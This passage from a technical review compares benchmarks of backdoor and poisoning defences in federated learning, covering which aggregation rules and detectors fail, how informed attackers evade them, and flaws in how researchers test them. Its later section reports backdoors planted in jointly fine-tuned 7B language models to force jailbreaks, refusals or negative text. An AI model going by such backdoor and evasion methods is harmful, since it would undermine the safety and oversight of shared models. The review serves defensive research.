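| Geometric median | 81.0% | 61.6% | 54.0% | 99.4% | 100% | 68.9% |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6% | 42.3% | 57.3% | 100% | 100% | 70.8% |
| Krum | 5.1% | 1.8% | 32.5% | 31.9% | 100% | 68.2% |
| FoolsGold | 86.5% | 22.6% | 14.5% | 100% | 100% | 10.2% |
| Robust learning rate | 11.3% | 23.4% | 2.8% | 64.5% | 60.8% | 27.9% |

(The paper prints the accuracies in an appendix on FEMNIST, but they fit its CIFAR-10 model, which had reached 74.0% before the attacks.)

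Krum made the fixed pattern, a small patch of pixels, much less effective, but the pattern worked more often under the trimmed mean and the geometric median than under plain averaging. Dao and colleagues explain that the attackers poisoned only 20 of every 64 training images, so their updates stayed close to honest ones. This explains why the two rules did not help, but not why they did worse than plain averaging. Perhaps the rules also discarded, or gave less weight to, honest values that would have diluted the backdoor.

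The methods rank differently when judged by how long the backdoor lasted. After the attack ended, the fixed pattern kept working more than half the time for 263 rounds with averaging, 20 with the trimmed mean and six with the median. An operator who expects a short attack long before the model's release might therefore still prefer the trimmed mean.

The robust learning rate, which reverses updates to parameters on which clients disagree, has some of the lowest average attack success rates in the table. But the rates varied widely, and each of the five attacks reached 100% at some point. When the server used the rule from the start, the model's accuracy was only 27.9%, and with FoolsGold it was no more accurate than guessing. The models in the attack tests were probably more accurate because they had already been trained by averaging, but a rule that prevents a model from learning its main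 task is still a poor defence.

IBA, whose attacker learns a trigger that people can hardly see, succeeded 100% of the time against every rule except the robust learning rate, against which it succeeded 60.8% of the time. But Dao and colleagues noticed that optimised triggers of this kind already worked on up to 60% of test images before any client had poisoned the model. Filtering updates cannot remove this weakness, because malicious updates did not cause it, so the server would have to make the model itself harder to fool. The 100% therefore overstates how badly the aggregation rules failed, and the 60.8% may be little more than the trigger could achieve without a backdoor.

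### The same defence against a sudden attack

The attackers in that test made small changes to the model over hundreds of rounds. Dao and colleagues also tested model replacement with the same fixed pattern. In that attack, the malicious clients took part in only one round and greatly enlarged their updates.

| Server's rule | Attack spread over 300 rounds | Attack in one round |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 58.2% | 99.4% |
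| Norm clipping | 48.9% | 0.0% |
| Median | 59.5% | 49.8% |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6% | 0.8% |
| Krum | 5.1% | 75.8% |

Krum and the trimmed mean swapped ranks. The enlarged updates were far from the honest ones but close to one another, which helped them get past Krum because it selects updates with near neighbours. Clipping and trimming easily handle enormous values. Since the attacker chooses the attack, an operator should judge each rule by the column in which it does worse.

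Results depend on the data as much as on the attack. On FEMNIST, Krum reduced A3FL's success rate from 60.1% to 3.4%, but edge-case backdoors succeeded 96.5% of the time with Krum and 91.6% with averaging. The divided trigger failed on FEMNIST even without a defence. On two text tasks, model replacement succeeded more than 95% of the time and stayed at that level for 200 rounds after the attack, but *BackFed* reports no defence results for those tasks.

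### Detectors that exclude the wrong clients

For the detectors, the benchmark also records precision and recall in rounds with at least one attacker. These are the CIFAR-10 results, with precision and recall for the fixed pattern:

| Detector | Precision | Recall | Fixed pattern succeeds | A3FL succeeds | IBA succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 4.1% | 11.5% | 84.2% | 99.6% | 100% |
| DeepSight | 6.7% | 10.4% | 68.2% | 96.9% | 100% |
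| FLDetector | 40.0% | 20.0% | 51.9% | 93.5% | 100% |
| BackdoorIndicator | 10.7% | 66.6% | 81.6% | 17.2% | 100% |
| Multi-Krum | 83.0% | 83.0% | 12.2% | 60.5% | 100% |

FLAME was worse than chance at detecting malicious clients. When each round draws ten clients from a pool of 100 that includes ten malicious ones, rounds with at least one attacker have about 1.5 on average. Excluding clients at random in those rounds would therefore give a precision of about 15%. FLAME's figures imply that it excluded about four of the ten clients per round, almost all of them honest. This would have raised the malicious share of the clients in the round from about 15% to 23%, which may be why the backdoor worked more often with FLAME than with no defence.

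BackdoorIndicator, which plants a signal in the model and checks whether it survives, seems to have stopped A3FL by flagging almost every client. It caught 93.5% of A3FL's malicious updates, but its precision was only 12.9%, about what flagging everyone would give. In rounds without attackers, it flagged 99.1% of the honest clients.

Multi-Krum did best, but the server gave it the number of malicious updates in each round. It excluded exactly that many, which is why its precision and recall are equal and why it raised no false alarms in rounds without attackers. A real server does not have this information, and even with it, Multi-Krum caught only 26.3% of the fixed-pattern updates and 2.1% of the edge-case ones on FEMNIST. DeepSight caught about a tenth of the fixed-pattern updates on CIFAR-10 but 93.7% of them on FEMNIST, where its precision was 58.1%. A good detection rate on one dataset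 therefore does not reliably predict a good rate on another.

### A second benchmark with a different favourite

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) present the FLPoison benchmark in *SoK: Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*. It tests 17 defences against 15 attacks, including both untargeted attacks and backdoors. With two datasets, two training algorithms and two ways of dividing the data, there are 2,040 settings. Every client takes part in every round, and the server has clean data when a defence needs it.

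The table gives averages over the eight untargeted attacks and the seven targeted ones, most of which are backdoors. Each cell shows the MNIST result first, then the CIFAR-10 result. DnC ("divide and conquer") finds the direction in which updates vary most and filters out the updates furthest along it.

| Defence | Accuracy under untargeted attacks | Success rate of targeted attacks |
|---|---|---|
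| Averaging | 62.4% / 57.2% | 76.7% / 57.9% |
| Norm clipping | 77.9% / 65.4% | 75.6% / 54.5% |
| Trimmed mean | 59.1% / 61.8% | 69.2% / 62.2% |
| Median | 72.5% / 68.8% | 42.4% / 54.5% |
| Krum | 58.4% / 60.2% | 29.1% / 9.0% |
| Multi-Krum | 57.2% / 64.6% | 32.5% / 8.6% |
| DnC | 83.3% / 69.8% | 53.2% / 17.6% |
| FLTrust | 92.0% / 72.0% | 18.8% / 46.3% |
| FLAME | 76.6% / 67.4% | 22.2% / 17.9% |

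A defence that preserves overall accuracy does not necessarily stop targeted attacks, and the converse also holds. FLTrust, which compares updates with one computed from clean data, preserved accuracy best on both datasets, but targeted attacks still succeeded against it 46.3% of the time on CIFAR-10. This fits the earlier argument that clean data reveal little about a trigger they do not contain. Krum showed the reverse pattern, resisting targeted attacks better but preserving less accuracy. Norm clipping protected accuracy on MNIST but barely affected targeted attacks.

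The simplest untargeted attacks, random noise and sign flipping, were among the most damaging on CIFAR-10 when averaged over all the defences. Those defences include plain averaging and several detectors that large random updates can overwhelm, so the result need not contradict the evidence that robust rules deal with these attacks easily. An attack that does well on average may be useless against the defence a particular server uses.

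Zhang, Liu and colleagues conclude that almost no defence is robust when clients' data differ. Their MNIST results, with one training step per round, support this. Under untargeted attacks, uneven data lowered FLAME's accuracy from 94.4% to 55.0% and DnC's from 95.1% to 66.1%, though FLTrust's fell only from 95.4% to 88.3%. The conclusion is too sweeping for CIFAR-10 with several local steps per round. DnC's accuracy fell only from 76.5% to 75.4%, and targeted attacks on Multi-Krum succeeded just 8.2% of the time on uneven data. That success rate would probably be higher with A3FL or IBA, two attacks that FLPoison does not include.

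As the share of attackers rose from 10% to 48% on MNIST, average accuracy under untargeted attacks dropped by about 35% with Krum and 20% with FLAME, but by only about 1% with FLTrust and DnC.

The two benchmarks disagree about FLAME, which is the best defence against backdoors in FLPoison and worse than no defence in BackFed. The data don't obviously explain the difference, because both benchmarks used the same network for CIFAR-10, poisoned about the same share of images, and made the data equally uneven in at least some runs. But FLPoison trained 20 clients together in its runs with several local steps, while BackFed drew ten clients from 100 and began the attack on a finished model. FLAME looks for a dense group containing more than half of the clients, which may be harder to find among ten. Dao and colleagues also warn that its clustering is sensitive to its settings and could exclude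 honest clients if poorly tuned. To tell which explanation is right, someone would have to run both versions of FLAME under both sets of conditions.

The defences also differ in computing time. In FLPoison, FoolsGold took 1,634 times as long as averaging and DeepSight took 1.71 million times as long, partly because DeepSight tests models on up to 20,000 random inputs. In BackFed, however, FoolsGold took 0.58 seconds per round and averaging took 0.35. Large multiples can be misleading because averaging takes almost no time. For most robust rules, which took 15 to 53 times as long as averaging in FLPoison, computing time is unlikely to be the deciding factor.

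### Attackers who know the defence

BackFed's attackers did not know which defence they faced. Many papers on defences do test an adaptive attacker, but Krauß and Dmitrienko (2023) point out in *Avoid Adversarial Adaption in Federated Learning by Multi-Metric Investigations* that these papers define the term differently, which makes their results hard to compare. An attacker might know only which rule the server uses, or might also know its settings, the honest clients' updates or the server's clean data, and a defence that withstands one of these attackers can fail against another.

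FLDetector predicts each client's next update from its past ones and flags clients that deviate. Khan and colleagues designed an adaptive attack in which malicious clients send updates close to the server's predictions. Some malicious clients escaped detection in all but one combination of dataset, training algorithm and share of attackers. FLDetector also removed honest clients by mistake, which added to the harm. It caught no attackers on FEMNIST, but this is weak evidence of the adaptive attack's strength, because FLDetector had also missed every attacker there in the earlier test with a standard attack.

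Fenaux and colleagues use a more general test, in which attackers know the server's rule, its settings and every honest update in the round before they send their own. Few real attackers would know this much, because ordinary clients do not see one another's updates. The assumption is borrowed from cryptography, where designers aim for systems that withstand the worst conceivable opponent and therefore all weaker ones. But a defence that fails against such an attacker may still stop a real one.

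Attacks broke all seven defences tested on CIFAR-10, using at most eight malicious clients out of 20. The table gives the smallest number of malicious clients that broke each defence, and the results at that number.

| Defence | Malicious clients needed, of 20 | Attack success rate | Main-task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 99.6% | 83.0% |
| Norm clipping | 1 | 90.5% | 87.9% |
| Krum | 1 | 97.3% | 78.9% |
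| Fine-tuning on clean data | 1 | 87.5% | 79.0% |
| Median of means | 2 | 99.8% | 83.5% |
| Median of means, repeated | 2 | 99.8% | 83.8% |
| FLAME | 2 | 55.6% | 82.2% |
| Multi-metrics detector | 4 | 98.9% | 76.2% |

In median of means, the server averages the updates within random groups and takes the median of those averages. The researchers also broke one of their own defences, the fine-tuning method. They do not define "broken" precisely, but they seem to mean an attack success rate above 50%. With eight malicious clients, the backdoor worked more than 98% of the time against every defence.

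Krum's results show that testing with uninformed attackers can make a defence look much stronger than it is. In BackFed's slow attack, a fixed pattern succeeded against Krum 5.1% of the time, while here a single informed attacker succeeded 97.3% of the time. The conditions also differed in other ways, since the informed attacker made up 5% of the clients in every round.

The defences fail because they have to be limited to protect honest clients or the main task, and an attacker can work within those limits. A filter has to accept some range of updates because honest clients differ, and an attacker who knows that range can look for the most harmful update within it. Narrowing the range excludes more honest clients. A limit on the length of updates still lets an attacker use the full permitted length in a harmful direction. A repair has to stop before it damages the model's ordinary abilities,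 so a backdoor that is embedded firmly enough can survive.

The paper describes attacks that it says break 13 defences, but Fenaux and colleagues ran only seven of them. MARS, MASA and AlignIns are among those they left for later, arguing that these detectors rely on principles similar to those of the detectors they had broken. They also expect their attack to break the multi-metric detector of Krauß and Dmitrienko, whose code is not public. For two combinations of older methods, they argue that breaking one component is enough. These predictions are untested but plausible, particularly for MASA, whose inventors assumed that attackers did not know the defence.

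### Combining a filter with a repair

Fenaux and colleagues' theory, described earlier, still leaves room for defence. In it, a filter stops malicious updates that are far from the honest ones, and a repair undoes the effect of those that are close. Distance is measured between the average malicious update and the average honest one.

Suppose the filter stops everything beyond a distance of 5 and the repair removes everything within 3. An attack at 4 then succeeds. If the repair worked up to 6, every attack would fail at one stage or the other.

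They added their fine-tuning method to six of the defences to see whether such pairs exist. The server held 2,000 clean images, 4% of the training data.

| Defence combined with fine-tuning | Malicious clients needed, of 20 | Attack success rate | Main-task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | Not broken by 8 | 13.7% | 74.9% |
| Krum | Not broken by 8 | 26.9% | 76.0% |
| Multi-metrics detector | Not broken by 8 | 35.5% | 79.6% |
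| Norm clipping | 4 | 67.9% | 83.5% |
| Median of means | 2 | 84.7% | 79.1% |
| Median of means, repeated | 2 | 94.3% | 81.2% |

Three of the six combinations withstood the attack. They also withstood it on MNIST and on unevenly divided CIFAR-10 data, and they stopped older attacks such as DBA and Neurotoxin almost completely. By contrast, a single attacker was enough to defeat Krum or fine-tuning alone. Adding the repair to median of means did not increase the number of attackers needed to defeat it. The theory explains why a pair might work, but it did not predict which pairs would.

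The paper calls the three remaining defences "undefeated", which also overstates their success. With the multi-metrics detector, the backdoor still worked on more than a third of triggered images, compared with 3% to 4% under the older attacks. That may be enough for an attacker who wants one fraudulent loan approved, or who can try several times. The defences also reduced accuracy. The three defended models scored between 74.9% and 79.6%, while an undefended model with eight attackers scored 84.6%.

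The combinations may also not have faced the strongest attack. Fenaux and colleagues argue that the best attack on the filter is also the best attack on the filter and repair together, because in both cases the attacker wants the largest distance that the filter accepts. They treat a backdoor's strength as a matter of distance alone, but two updates of the same length can change different parameters, and a repair may remove one backdoor more easily than the other. If they are wrong, the combinations may have faced an attacker who was fully informed about the filter but not specially prepared for the repair.

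Experiments by Lian and colleagues suggest that this can happen. They compared a whole trigger with one divided among the four corners of the image. Defences that filter updates treated the two alike. The server then used Neural Cleanse, a repair method that reconstructs a likely trigger and trains the model to ignore it. After this repair, the attack success rate was 23.0 points higher for the divided trigger than for the whole one. Neural Cleanse differs from fine-tuning, so the result does not refute the theory, but it shows that triggers that pass a filter equally well can differ in how well they survive a repair.

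These results may also depend on keeping the server's clean images secret. The attackers knew the rule, its settings and the honest updates, but the paper does not list the images among the things they knew. Such knowledge mattered greatly for SURA, a detector presented in *Data-Efficient Unlearning-Based Backdoor Detection in Federated Learning* (2026). Like MASA, SURA uses clean data to test how models respond to unlearning, but it needs only ten images. When attackers adapted both the size and the direction of their updates, the backdoor succeeded 0.37% of the time if they lacked the server's exact images and 94.91% of the time if they had them. SURA is a different defence, and fine-tuning on 2,000 images may depend less on secrecy. Still, a worst-case test should give the attacker the data, especially if the server takes them from a public collection, as Fenaux and colleagues suggest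 it could.

The three combinations that withstood the attacks also require access to individual updates, which ordinary secure aggregation prevents. A few hospitals with one trusted member could arrange that access and supply the clean data more easily than a company that trains on millions of phones.

As of early December 2026, no independent group appears to have replicated or rebutted the claim that the three combinations withstand informed attackers. Fenaux and colleagues tested only image classifiers and call for work on text and audio. The result is promising, but the same research group designed both the defence and the attacks on it. It remains provisional until other researchers attack the combinations directly, with access to the clean data and using attacks that account for the repair.

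## Where the evaluation of defences is weakest

Khan and colleagues surveyed 50 papers on defences from leading venues and found six recurring faults in how researchers test them.

| Fault | How common | Effect on the results |
|---|---|---|
| Testing on MNIST alone | About 30% | Attacks may do little damage even without a defence |
| Giving all clients similar data | About half | Malicious updates stand out |
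| Using a slow training algorithm | About 40% | Attackers get more rounds in which to do harm |
| Leaving out the cross-device setting | 76% | Attackers can take part in every round |
| Using naive attacks, such as random noise | About 40% | The defence never meets an attacker who has prepared for it |
| Reporting no results for individual clients | 96% | An average can hide large losses |

In a test of how the dataset affects the trimmed mean, 20% of clients carried out the Fang attack. The attack lowered accuracy by less than one point on MNIST but by up to 50 points on CIFAR-10, so a paper that used only MNIST would have reported an almost perfect defence.

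The exact losses also depend on other choices. In a separate CIFAR-10 experiment with a different network, the same attack reduced accuracy by 28 points. On MNIST, it reduced accuracy from 98% to 96% with FedAvg (a slightly larger loss than the paper gives elsewhere), but from 92% to 80% with FedSGD, a slower algorithm in which clients take only one step per round. With FedSGD, the attackers had 2,000 rounds to work with instead of 50.

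Average accuracy can hide how unevenly an attack affects classes and clients. In the CIFAR-10 experiment with the 28-point loss, accuracy on one of the ten classes fell from 75.8% to 17.3%. On FEMNIST, the attack lowered overall accuracy from 82% to 66%, and most individual clients ended up below 66%. Only two of the 50 papers reported results that would have revealed these differences.

### Errors in published code

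A well-designed test can still give wrong results if its code contains mistakes. Dao and colleagues found several mistakes in the official code of well-known attacks when they built the *BackFed* benchmark.

Most of the attacks added the trigger after normalisation, the rescaling of pixel values that usually happens before an image enters a network. They should have added it to the original image. Suppose normalisation subtracts 0.5 from each value and divides by 0.25, so that black (0) becomes −2 and white (1) becomes 2. An attacker who adds the trigger after this step could set a pixel to 3, which corresponds to a brightness of 1.25. No real image contains a pixel brighter than white, so the test would measure an attack that nobody could carry out.

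The other errors affected single attacks:

- A3FL's code let pixel values range from −2 to 2, although Dao and colleagues say that normalised values must lie between 0 and 1. This is an error if normalisation only scales pixels to that range. With the kind of normalisation in the example above, −2 to 2 would be correct.
- Neurotoxin's code used the same data to plant the backdoor and to test it. A model can memorise its training examples, so this test does not show whether the trigger works on new inputs.
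- 3DFed's code calculated distances incorrectly in its version of the DeepSight detector, which made the detector much worse at finding malicious updates.

All of these errors would make the attacks look stronger. Dao and colleagues describe the effect of a correction only for A3FL. They say its performance fell "significantly" but give no figure. In their own tests, A3FL still succeeded 96.9% of the time against plain averaging on CIFAR-10. If they used the corrected code in those tests, as seems likely, the attack does not depend on the error.

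Some differences between papers come from undocumented choices rather than mistakes. The results of the Neurotoxin attack, for example, depend on whether the malicious clients all train on the same data. If the data differ, each client picks a different set of little-used parameters. Together they alter more of the parameters that honest clients also change, so honest training erases the backdoor sooner. Dao and colleagues say researchers have largely ignored this factor. They also warn that their own code may contain errors.

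### Why the last round can mislead

A backdoor's success rate can change sharply from one round to the next. Honest clients' updates counteract the backdoor, and random selection may include several malicious clients in one round and none in the next. Papers often report only the last round's rate, which may be unusually high or low.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues propose using the last 10% of rounds instead. If n is the number of rounds in that period and aₜ is the attack success rate in round t, the average and the variation are

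μ = (1/n) Σ aₜ

σ = √[(1/n) Σ (aₜ − μ)²]

They call σ a variance, but it is a standard deviation, because the formula takes a square root. Their printed formulas also sum one more round than they divide by, so an attack that always succeeded would average 110% in a run of 100 rounds. Summing over exactly n rounds corrects this.

Consider two attacks on a model trained for 100 rounds.

| | Attack A | Attack B |
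|---|---|---|
| Success in rounds 91 to 99 (%) | 20, 30, 10, 40, 20, 30, 10, 20, 25 | 72, 68, 70, 71, 69, 70, 72, 68, 70 |
| Success in round 100 | 95% | 70% |
| Average, μ | 30% | 70% |
| Standard deviation, σ | 23.3 points | 1.3 points |

Attack B is far more dangerous than attack A, even though A looks stronger in the last round. If the operator had stopped training one round earlier, A would have worked only 25% of the time. Chen, Zhao and colleagues apply the same two measures to main-task accuracy, because an attack that lowers it is easier to notice.

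An average success rate taken late in the attack can also mislead. In BackFed's CIFAR-10 tests of the robust learning rate, the edge-case backdoor averaged only 2.8% near the end of the attack. Yet its reported lifespan after the attackers left was 133 rounds, so its success rate must have risen back above 50% after they left.

How long a backdoor lasts depends on the server's learning rate, which sets how far the server moves the model towards the combined update. Dao and colleagues found that at a high rate, a fixed-pattern backdoor took hold faster but honest clients also erased it faster. At a rate of 0.1, both happened more slowly. They used 0.1 when comparing defences, so the backdoors might have disappeared sooner in a system with a higher rate.

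### A wider review of backdoor defences

These faults also appear outside federated learning. *SoK: The Last Line of Defense* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences of all kinds, most of them from nine leading security and AI conferences. About 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on ImageNet-1K, a much harder collection of over a million images in 1,000 classes. About 5% of the papers reported how long the defence took to run. Fewer than half reported accuracy on clean inputs, which readers need to tell whether a defence removed the backdoor by ruining the model.

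The review is inconsistent about how often researchers test defences against adaptive attackers. Its introduction says they almost never do, but the review counts such tests in 58% of papers (67% at security conferences and 55% at AI conferences). The count is more informative, and it suggests that the quality of these tests is a bigger problem than their absence. Several defences that Fenaux and colleagues broke had already passed their designers' adaptive tests.

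Abad and colleagues also ran 2,798 successful experiments on centrally trained image models. On MNIST, the defence PDB kept accuracy at about 99% and attack success below 10%. On ImageNet-1K, PDB did not finish within the time limit, and only Meta-Sift both stopped the attacks and kept the model useful. The other defences let the backdoor through, destroyed the model's accuracy or failed to finish. Abad and colleagues used each defence's default settings, which they admit probably made some look worse than they are, but an operator facing an unknown attack would also find it hard to choose better settings.

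One study repeated a CIFAR-100 experiment ten times for each defence. Accuracy was stable for most defences, but the attack success rate varied widely between runs for more than half. A single run can therefore make a defence look good by luck. Client selection adds another source of chance in federated learning, so repeated runs are at least as important there.

### Beyond images

Most tests of federated defences use image classification. BackFed reports no defence results for its text tasks, and Chen, Zhao and colleagues tested no defences. A bank protecting a fraud model, or a company protecting a keyboard model, has to rely mainly on tests by the defences' designers.

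The same gap exists for large language models, which several organisations can adapt together without pooling their documents. They usually do this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small addition to it. A large parameter matrix W becomes W + BA, where B and A are much smaller matrices. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, B is 4,096 by 32 and A is 32 by 4,096, then B and A together have one sixty-fourth as many parameters as W. The clients send only B and A to the server.

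*FedGraph* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested backdoors and defences in this setting on three open models with about 7 billion parameters each (LLaMA2-7B-Chat, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B). Ten clients with mildly different data took part in each of 20 rounds. Up to four were malicious from the first round; these trained on a mixture of clean and poisoned examples and enlarged their updates by 20%. The attacks used five known backdoor methods and had four goals: making the model comply with harmful requests (a jailbreak), write negative text, refuse to answer, or misclassify the sentiment of a sentence.

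FedGraph, the defence they propose, looks for clients that are too alike:

1. The server connects any two clients whose updates have a cosine similarity above 0.8.
2. For each client, it calculates how many connections the client has, how often the client lies on the shortest path between two others, and how close it is to the rest of the network.
3. It looks for a group of more than half the clients with similar values and excludes everyone outside it.

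If four attackers are all connected to one another and six honest clients have no connections, each attacker has three connections. The honest clients form the larger group, even though their updates are all different. A lone attacker would also have no connections, so FedGraph could miss it, as FoolsGold can.

The table averages the LLaMA2 results over the five backdoor methods. Each cell gives the attack success rate without the trigger, then with it. FreqFed is a detector that examines the frequency components of updates.

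| Attacker's goal | Averaging | FLAME | FreqFed | FedGraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | 44% / 47% | 42% / 46% | 45% / 46% | 0% / 7% |
| Negative text | 1% / 68% | 2% / 74% | 1% / 72% | 0% / 0% |
| Refusal | 0% / 61% | 0% / 59% | 0% / 60% | 0% / 7% |
| Misclassification | 45% / 72% | 41% / 76% | 41% / 68% | 40% / 41% |

FLAME and FreqFed barely helped, while FedGraph removed most of the effect. With plain averaging, the model complied with harmful requests almost as often without the trigger as with it, so the attack had weakened its safety training in general instead of planting a hidden backdoor. An operator could detect this with an ordinary safety test. Negative text and refusals, by contrast, almost never appeared without the trigger.

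Chen, Xu and colleagues say FedGraph consistently reduces attack success below 10%, but their results do not support this. The misclassification rate stayed at about 40%, though it was equally high without the trigger, probably because the task has only two possible answers. Real exceptions included a jailbreak attack on LLaMA2 that still succeeded 21% of the time with the trigger, compared with 0% without it.

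Size alone cannot explain why older detectors fail on language-model updates, although it has been proposed as part of the reason. With LoRA, each LLaMA2 client sends about 16.8 million parameters, not much more than the roughly 11 million of the ResNet-18 network that BackFed uses for CIFAR-10.

Other research has found FreqFed more effective. Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026), in *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, trained Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B to answer questions, with ten clients and 100 rounds. As long as fewer than half the clients had poisoned data, both Krum and FreqFed kept attack success close to zero. The clients' data were alike, which makes detection easier. The attacks and training settings also differed from those in the FedGraph tests, so it is unclear which difference mattered most.

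Zhao and colleagues mainly studied a case with no malicious clients, in which an attacker poisons a public source that honest organisations all use for training data. When 10% of the data was poisoned and spread over all clients, the backdoor worked 93% to 99.5% of the time. With only 2% poisoned, it still worked more than 70% of the time. Krum and FreqFed failed once more than half the clients were affected, even though every client was honest, because the poisoned updates were then the normal ones.

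*ProtegoFed* (2026) responds to this kind of threat by looking for poisoned examples in the clients' data instead of examining their updates. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) considers a dishonest server, which could switch off any defence it runs. In tests on LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, the poisoned models answered ordinary questions almost as well as clean ones.

These experiments use small models, and the two whose set-ups are described above have only ten clients. They provide little evidence about much larger models or networks of phones.

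### How tests can favour both sides

Khan and colleagues warn that poor tests give a false sense of security, while Chen, Zhao and colleagues say that poor tests overstate the danger. Both can be right about the same experiment, because researchers often give the attacker too many clients and too little skill. If 20% of the clients send crude malicious updates in every round, the updates badly damage a model trained with plain averaging, but a defence can easily filter them out.

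Suppose a defence is tested against an attacker who controls unrealistically many clients and does not know about the defence. The attack lowers accuracy by 50 points without the defence and by one point with it, so the defence appears to save 49 points. A realistic attacker, with fewer clients and knowledge of the defence, might lower accuracy by five points without it and four points with it, so the defence would save only one point. The first test overstates the danger to an undefended system and understates the danger to a defended one, and both errors make the defence look more valuable than it is.

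Khan and colleagues also found that greater differences between clients' data made an untargeted attack on the trimmed mean stronger, while Chen, Zhao and colleagues found that backdoors became less reliable when clients differed in their data, devices and connections. These results do not contradict each other, because the studies measured different kinds of attack and the second used plain averaging, which does not try to detect attackers. Varied honest updates help an attacker hide from a defence, but hiding gives no advantage under plain averaging.

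### A minimum test

The recommendations in these papers, and the errors they found, suggest a minimum standard for testing a new defence:

1. Describe the attacker fully: the share of clients it controls, how the server selects them, what the attacker knows, and whether its clients share data. Run one test with random selection from a large population and one in which a few organisations take part in every round. If the defence cannot work in one of these settings, say so.
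2. Use at least two tasks. One should be harder than MNIST and have data that are naturally divided among people or organisations, and one should not involve images.
3. Train with FedAvg or another fast algorithm, and put equal effort into tuning every defence.
4. Use a simple attack, a strong recent one, and an adaptive one designed by someone who knows the defence and its settings. For backdoors, include both a sudden and a gradual attack.
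5. Run every test with and without the defence, and with and without the attack. Check how often the attacker's chosen output appears without the trigger, and how often the trigger works before any poisoning.
6. Report the average and standard deviation over the last 10% of rounds, the highest success rate, and how long a backdoor lasts. Repeat each run with different random choices.
7. Report accuracy for individual clients and classes. For a detector, also report how many honest clients it excludes when nobody is attacking.
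8. Measure running time, memory and communication on the same hardware as plain averaging. Chai, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey for Federated Learning Evaluations*, recommend reporting accuracy, efficiency and security together, because an improvement in one often worsens another.
9. Publish the code. Add triggers before normalisation, keep the data for planting a backdoor separate from the data for testing it, and reproduce a known result before reporting new ones.

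With two settings, two tasks, three attacks plus a no-attack case, and five repeats, this takes 160 training runs, half of them without the defence. The experiments by Abad and colleagues averaged about an hour and a half each. At that rate, 160 runs would take about ten days of computing, though large language models would take much longer. Abad and colleagues suggest that researchers maintain a public list of baseline results. If it included the 80 runs without the defence, researchers would need to do only the other 80 for each new paper.
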